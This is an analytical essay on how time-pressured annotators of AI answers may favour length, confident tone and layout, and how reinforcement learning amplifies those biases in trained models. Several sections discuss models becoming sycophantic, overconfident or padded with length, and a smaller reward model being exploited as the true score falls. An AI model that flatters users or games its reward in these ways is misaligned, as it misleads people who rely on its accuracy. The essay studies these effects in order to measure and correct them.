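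An annotator who rereads the eventual winner may be checking her choice, or she may already have settled on it and be looking for reasons to keep it, as the work on freezing would suggest. An annotator who doesn't return to the prompt may also forget a detail of the question, such as the country the tenant lives in. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people's eye movements as they judged AI answers, and found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the others. This too leaves open whether the reading led to the preference or followed from it.

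In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters took less time to give high scores than low ones. They also answered questions about presentation faster than questions about accuracy or completeness. Good answers may be easier to score. But if finding fault takes longer than approving, a rater with a target to meet has a reason to approve.

### What a fast choice can mean

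Psychologists often explain the time people take over a choice with a drift-diffusion model. The person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. Call the rate at which evidence builds up for the better answer v, and the amount she wants before choosing a. In the simplest version:

P(picks the better answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

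The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Easy pairs and skilled annotators both have a high v. A careless annotator has a low a, which is much like a low sufficiency threshold. The table gives invented examples, with time in minutes.

| Annotator and pair | v | a | Average time | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, easy pair | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | over 99% |
| Careful, hard pair | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 88% |
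| Careless, easy pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Careless, hard pair | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 73% |

A choice made in about a minute could come from a careful annotator with an easy pair, who is almost always right, or a careless one with a hard pair, who is wrong more than a quarter of the time. A contractor can't tell which from the time alone. A rule that flags everyone under 60 seconds would catch careless annotators mostly on easy pairs, where they do little harm. The lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues are a real case in which less time went with better judgement. Their comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes and were more accurate than their rubric scores, which took a median of 4.73 minutes.

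Extreme speed is a better warning sign. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) normally excluded participants who answered faster than a set minimum. When the researchers included them, accuracy in every condition moved towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. This suggests that the fastest participants were clicking at random, as one contractor admitted doing, rather than relying more on surface cues.

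The drift-diffusion model also poses a problem for the persuasion argument, because in this model hurry alone does not make cues matter more relative to content. Its first equation has the same form as the one developers use to fit reward models, with 2av in place of the gap between two scores. If a hurried annotator halves a, every gap halves, whether it comes from accuracy or from length. Hurry favours cues in a model like this only if evidence from cues arrives before evidence from content. That is plausible for length and layout, which an annotator sees before reading, but less obvious for a confident tone.

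Several researchers now want to use response times in training. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, and on image comparisons its method beat others that use only the choices. This makes sense when annotators are careful, but with hurried annotators it could worsen bias toward longer answers, because a quick choice based on length would count as a strong preference.

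*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates a from the data but assumes it is the same for everyone, which can't be true if some annotators are more careful than others. *ResponseRank* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that response time relates to preference strength in the same way throughout the data.

Researchers can't check much of this on public data because the standard preference datasets don't include response times. Recording them would take very little extra software.

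### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Even unhurried annotators are less consistent than training methods assume. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate would result if each person had a settled favourite and picked it 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Choices first marked as only "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

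Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. In two public datasets, they looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. About 20% of the pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a set of rated AI answers, and 36% in PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. The PluriHarms figure is higher partly because its pairs were matched more loosely.

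One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded one.

Annotators' inconsistency seems to be more than noise that averages out. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but random clicking is a simpler explanation and may be enough. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. If careful annotators give harmful requests 75, the random clicker will look permissive on those requests and strict on harmless ones.

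The paper mentions that time pressure encourages snap judgements but doesn't test this, and neither dataset was designed to. It rejects inattention as the whole explanation because the inconsistencies also appear among annotators who passed attention checks. If so, longer deadlines would fix only part of the problem, because an annotator with no view on how good a greeting is won't form one even with ten minutes to decide.

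Strain might matter as well as time pressure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters under sustained psychological strain may favour answers that comfort and validate. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it, partly by comparing the emotional style of finished models, but many things besides rater strain affect that style.

### An experiment that would settle it

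The studies described so far lack either a group with more time or a cue that the researchers controlled. A decisive experiment would build on the tests suggested earlier for tone and length, and would again use an independent judge of accuracy, such as a housing lawyer. Some pairs would have one accurate answer and others two, and in every pair only one answer would have the cue.

The annotators should be professionals working for normal pay under a real client's instructions. The researchers would randomly give each person half the time an ordinary reader needs to read both answers once, that much time, or four times as much. For two 500-word answers, that is about 2, 4 or 17 minutes. Basing the limit on reading time would keep annotators from being more rushed on long pairs than on short ones.

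For each deadline, the researchers would then fit

ln(odds of choosing B) = q × ΔQ + c × ΔC

where ΔQ is 1 if only B is accurate, −1 if only A is, and 0 if they are equally accurate, and ΔC does the same for the cue. The value of c is the cue weight. The table starts with the careful annotators from the earlier example and adds three things hurry might do to them.

| | q | c | Accurate answer wins, cue equal | Answer with the cue wins, accuracy equal | Accurate answer beats a wrong one that has the cue |
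|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 55% | 77% |
| Hurry adds noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 67% | 52% | 65% |
| Hurry weakens content only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Hurry also strengthens the cue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 45% |

The last column is the one that matters to a developer. The third and fourth rows show how the two readings of the ELM's "relatively more important" would look in practice. If the cue is length, c might also fall, because the longer answer takes more effort to read.

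A second random division, in which half the annotators learn that their bonus depends on agreeing with the lawyer, would separate those who can't read carefully from those who don't care to. Under a short deadline, it would also test whether higher stakes can increase a cue's influence, a point on which the ELM and the HSM disagree.

Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Asking about accuracy first would teach annotators to look for it, so the researchers should ask for the preference first and put accuracy questions to a different group. They should also show some pairs of answers twice, several days apart, to learn how much of any difference is ordinary inconsistency.

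Tracking what people read would help to explain the result. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes software that records a person's gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while they compare two answers. The researchers also randomly tell the models to use bullet points, to see whether layout changes how people read. Adding a deadline to this set-up would show whether hurried annotators skip the content of a long answer or read it without having time to check it.

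The experiment would not be expensive. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in how often the answer with the cue wins, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 370 choices between equally accurate answers per deadline. Detecting a rise to only 58% takes about 4,300, which would cost about $5,400 per deadline at five minutes a choice and $15 an hour. The researchers would need more choices than this, because one annotator's choices resemble each other, and they would need enough different annotators.

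Contractors already change time limits often, so comparing their records from before and after a change would be even cheaper, but the results would be hard to trust. On the project that Victoria described to Bianet, the client cut the time for each task at about the point when the workforce tripled, so either could have caused a change in the ratings. If the client had introduced the new limit for a randomly chosen half of the annotators first, its records would have supplied most of what the experiment needs.

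## From hurried ratings to the behaviour of a trained model

An annotator with seconds left picks answer B in the lease example because it looks thorough. By the next morning she may have no opinion of B, and if a colleague pointed out that B misstates the law, she would probably change her mind at once. According to the ELM's seventh postulate, attitudes that rest mostly on cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behaviour less well.

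*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* bases its explanation largely on memory. A reader who weighs arguments compares each one with what she already knows, and doing this repeatedly ties her opinion to her reasons for it. A reader who relies on a cue may think about the subject only once, so she has little to recall when someone asks again. She may also hold her opinion less firmly if she remembers giving it little thought.

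None of this protects the ratings, because a rater, like a voter, chooses only once, and developers record the choice immediately. Petty and Cacioppo point out that advertisers and political campaigns have to keep reminding people of a cue, but that the reminders may be enough to sell a product or win a vote.

Asking her again the next day might not reveal the problem either. She would see the same six numbered points and apply the same rule of thumb, so ratings that depend on a cue can be very consistent. To make use of the weakness of these opinions, a developer would have to challenge them before the annotator submits her rating. For example, the software could show her the strongest objection to the answer she picked and let her switch. If the ELM is right, annotators who relied on a cue would switch more often than those who had weighed the content, but the extra step takes time that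 hurried annotators don't have.

### Two kinds of haste

The equation from the experiment proposed earlier can show what hurried choices do to a model. Written for answer A, it is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q × ΔQ + c × ΔC)))

ΔQ is how much better A is than B, and ΔC is how much more of the cue it has. Both are now measured in standard deviations across the answers the model writes before training. The annotators give quality the weight q and the cue the weight c. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores each answer r = q × Q + c × C. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a similar set-up in a simulation with 20 features. Its biased labeller has the true weights plus an error in one random direction, and a larger error makes more of its labels wrong.

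Haste can change the weights in two ways. The figures in this table are invented. The last two columns apply when one answer is ahead by 1 standard deviation.

| Annotators | q | c | Better answer wins, cue equal | Answer with more of the cue wins, quality equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.2 | 73% | 55% |
| Hurried, with random errors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62% | 52% |
| Hurried, relying on the cue | 0.5 | 0.6 | 62% | 65% |

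Random errors halve both weights but leave quality five times as important as the cue. With about four times as many ratings, the developer can estimate the smaller weights with the same relative precision. The reward scores will also be half as far apart, but she can correct that by training the language model harder on them.

If the annotators rely on the cue, more ratings of the same kind give the developer a more precise estimate of what hurried annotators prefer, but don't bring it closer to what careful ones prefer. With 1,000 ratings, her estimate of the cue weight would be 0.6, give or take about 0.1. With 100,000, it would still be 0.6, give or take about 0.01.

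Experiments that deliberately corrupt ratings support the first half of this argument. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs and found reward models fairly robust to it. Swapping 30% of pairs is severe, since an answer that won 80% of the time would then win only 62%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced ratings with random ones. On a standard test, its reward model picked the better answer 80.4% of the time when a quarter of the ratings were random, 75.7% when half were, 72.2% when three quarters were, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were.

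The evidence on consistent errors is less direct. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that performance barely changed when annotators' ratings shifted consistently, but *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that consistently high or low ratings harmed performance more than random noise did. The results probably differ because the first study measured whether the system ranked answers correctly, and the second measured how well it predicted the ratings themselves. An annotator who adds a point to every rating doesn't change the ranking. Neither study simulated annotators who change the ranking by favouring one feature of an answer.

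The errors real raters make in haste are also unlikely to be purely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. If errors cluster on those prompts, extra ratings help least on the questions that most need careful judgement.

Annotators' errors may also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical case in which 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A shared deadline could create such a correlation, though nobody has measured it.

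### How training enlarges a preference

Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this balance has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of training. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

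In the earlier example, annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which gives the longer answer a score about 0.4 higher. If the original model writes long and short answers equally often, training at strength 1 makes 60% of its answers long, matching the annotators' preference. The share rises to 69% at strength 2 and 88% at strength 5. A mild preference in the ratings can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

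The same formula works for features that vary by degree. If a feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying that curve by e^(t × x) produces the same curve centred on t. If the reward is q × Q + c × C and quality and the cue are unrelated, average quality therefore rises by β × q and the average level of the cue by β × c.

At strength 2, careful ratings raise quality by 2.0 standard deviations and the cue by 0.4. The average answer would then be better than about 98% of the original model's answers. Hurried ratings, from annotators who rely on the cue, raise quality by only 1.0 and the cue by 1.2, so the model improves more on the cue than on quality. Its average answer would be better than 84% of the original model's answers.

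A developer who noticed the smaller gain in quality might increase the training strength. At strength 4, the hurried ratings would raise quality by 2.0, as careful ratings did at strength 2, but they would raise the cue by 2.4 instead of 0.4. The random errors in the other hurried case are harmless by comparison, because doubling the strength there gives exactly the result of careful ratings.

### When the cue goes with quality

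Longer answers are often more complete, and a model that knows a subject may write about it more firmly. If quality and the cue have a correlation of 0.5, selecting answers for one also partly selects for the other. Quality then rises by β × (q + 0.5c) and the cue by β × (c + 0.5q).

| Ratings used, at strength 2 | Quality, no correlation | Cue, no correlation | Quality, correlation 0.5 | Cue, correlation 0.5 |
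|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +2.0 | +0.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Hurried, relying on the cue | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

The hurried ratings now do about three quarters as well on quality as the careful ones, instead of half as well. This is a reasonable argument for relying on cues as long as they stay correlated with quality.

The correlation between the cue and quality may not last, because it describes answers that the original model wrote. The formula only changes how often the model gives each of those answers, so the correlation stays intact. But training changes the model, which can start writing answers that it would almost never have written before. Adding three headings or deleting the word "usually" is easier than getting the law right, so much of the easiest reward may come from answers that have more of the cue and are no better. Once every answer has six numbered points,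 nobody can use the points to identify the good ones.

If the correlation fell to zero, the hurried ratings would again raise quality by 1.0. If it turned negative, for example because extra length consisted mostly of unsupported claims, the gain would be smaller still. At a correlation of −0.5, quality would rise by only 0.4.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that shows this kind of breakdown. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained against a smaller model that imitated it. The smaller model's score kept rising after the large model's score had begun to fall.

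### What published analyses find

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training makes agreement with the user more common if the original model's agreeing answers tend to get high rewards, and rarer if they tend to get low rewards. The change depends on the covariance between agreement and e^(β × r) among the original model's answers, where r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training optimises for reward. The proof covers any behaviour that can be scored within fixed limits, so it also applies to length or a firm tone.

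The analysis adds two qualifications that matter for hurried ratings. First, training increases a behaviour only slightly when the original model rarely shows it. In the earlier length example at strength 2, a model that writes long answers half the time ends up at 69%, but one that writes them 2% of the time ends up at only about 4%. Second, annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs without training the model to agree more. The effect depends on the average lead in score, so a few large deficits can outweigh many small leads. If nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%, the correcting answers have a slight lead on average.

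A deadline could upset that balance. An annotator with time to check might rate an answer that agrees with the user but is badly wrong far below the alternative, and such ratings keep the reward model from favouring agreement on average. A hurried annotator may miss the error and give the agreeing answer another narrow win.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less on the others.

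Amplification also strengthens what the ratings get right, so it doesn't always make models worse. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and perfect training. The researchers also told the model which answers should agree, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for answers it would write unprompted. Their work doesn't involve deadlines.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' ratings, because a person who holds a mistaken belief will favour answers that share it. This fits the earlier prediction that flattery sways annotators less than users.

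The reward model can also strengthen a preference before any reinforcement learning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models when one answer had an added surface feature. Reward models favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did, and length and flattery somewhat more. Their preference for structured answers was closest to people's. So for some cues, a reward model probably doesn't copy annotators' weights exactly, and an annotator who slightly favours technical terms may help to train a model that favours them strongly.

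### Longer and more confident answers after training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much longer a model's answers became in three settings. Only the first used human annotators' choices between answers; the second used votes on a technical question site, and the third used automatically generated preferences.

| Source of preferences | Average length before training, in tokens | Average length after training | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
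|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Site votes, technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Automatic, conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

With the human ratings, nearly all the improvement in score came from writing longer answers. Yet in all three datasets, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. This roughly matches the formula's prediction that a small bias in the choices leads to a large change in the model.

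The researchers also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models then compared answers to the general questions, and they preferred the answers from the model trained this way to the original model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with the reward model. These judges may favour length too, so the similar win rates don't prove that the two trained models were equally good.

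Growth in length is not evidence of hurried ratings, because answers also grew longer without paid annotators. No one varied how long the human annotators had, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare deadlines either. Testing whether time pressure matters would require training one reward model on hurried choices and another on unhurried choices between the same answers, then training a language model with each.

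The preference for longer answers may also weaken when the difference in length is very large. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. A single weight on length can't describe this pattern. A reward model trained on enough very long answers could learn to stop rewarding extra length, but one trained mostly on moderate differences might keep rewarding it well past the point where people prefer it.

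Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a publicly available reward model. Ordinary training changed neither the Llama model's expressed confidence nor its accuracy. Its confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for length.

### What a developer can correct

The penalty shortened the answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked. The researchers say that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. In the lease example, the easiest way to shorten answer A is to cut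 the statement that the outcome depends on the contract.

Correcting one cue can therefore strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link in 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict. Other readers had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle favour flattery too, although it had no clear effect on flattery in their training experiment.

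In the invented example, a penalty works well if the developer knows the right size for it. The table starts from the hurried ratings and the assumption that quality and the cue are unrelated.

| Correction | Effect on the weights | Rise in quality | Rise in the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q = 0.5, c = 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ten times as many hurried ratings | None | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Majority vote of three hurried annotators | Both grow by about half | 1.5 | 1.8 |
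| Half the ratings from careful annotators | q ≈ 0.7, c ≈ 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 on the cue | q = 0.5, c = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The same penalty, with training twice as strong | q = 0.5, c = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The last row matches the result of careful ratings. But the developer can work out that the penalty should be 0.5 only by comparing hurried ratings with careful ones, so she still needs some careful ratings. She also has to measure the cue, and software can count words more easily than it can judge whether an answer sounds more expert than it is.

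If quality and the cue are positively correlated, penalising the cue also reduces the gain in quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected hurried ratings raised quality by 1.6. A penalty that removed the cue from the reward altogether would cut this gain to 1.0, and a stricter one that kept the cue from rising at all would cut it to 0.75. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from growing, and apply it only to prompts that contain such a belief. This leaves the rest of the reward unchanged but requires software that can reliably detect agreement.

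Majority voting helps most with random errors. When three annotators judge independently, an answer that each would choose 62% of the time for its quality wins the vote 68% of the time, and one that each would choose 65% of the time for its cue wins 71% of the time. Both leads over 50% grow by about half, so voting doesn't change the balance between quality and the cue.

Some developers might go further and discard pairs on which annotators disagree. In the example, when one answer is better and the other has more of the cue, the hurried annotators split nearly evenly, and three of them would all agree on only about 25% of such pairs. When the better answer also has more of the cue, they would all agree on about 44%. Keeping only unanimous pairs would therefore remove a larger share of the first kind, which help a reward model distinguish quality from the cue.

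Extra annotators would help more if they worked under different conditions. If a developer gave the second annotator of each pair three times as long, she could see whether the two groups weigh length or tone differently. She could then use the difference to set the penalty, or use only the slower group's ratings.

Singhal and colleagues tried several other remedies. On the general questions, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model held average length to 120 tokens instead of 230, but the answers lost to those from ordinary training in 55% of simulated votes. In the other two settings, it hardly shortened the answers. Directly penalising length often stopped the training from working.

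They also balanced the human ratings so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward model's scores then stopped rising with length, but its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Apparently, much of what it had learned from those annotators was that they preferred longer answers.

Arenas that adjust their rankings for style don't change how the models write. A developer has to check the trained model itself. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads the model to write different answers from the ones in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

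They recommend training a model briefly on the corrected reward and then measuring its length, confidence, flattery and accuracy together. For hurried ratings, the accuracy check would need judges who have time to look up the law.
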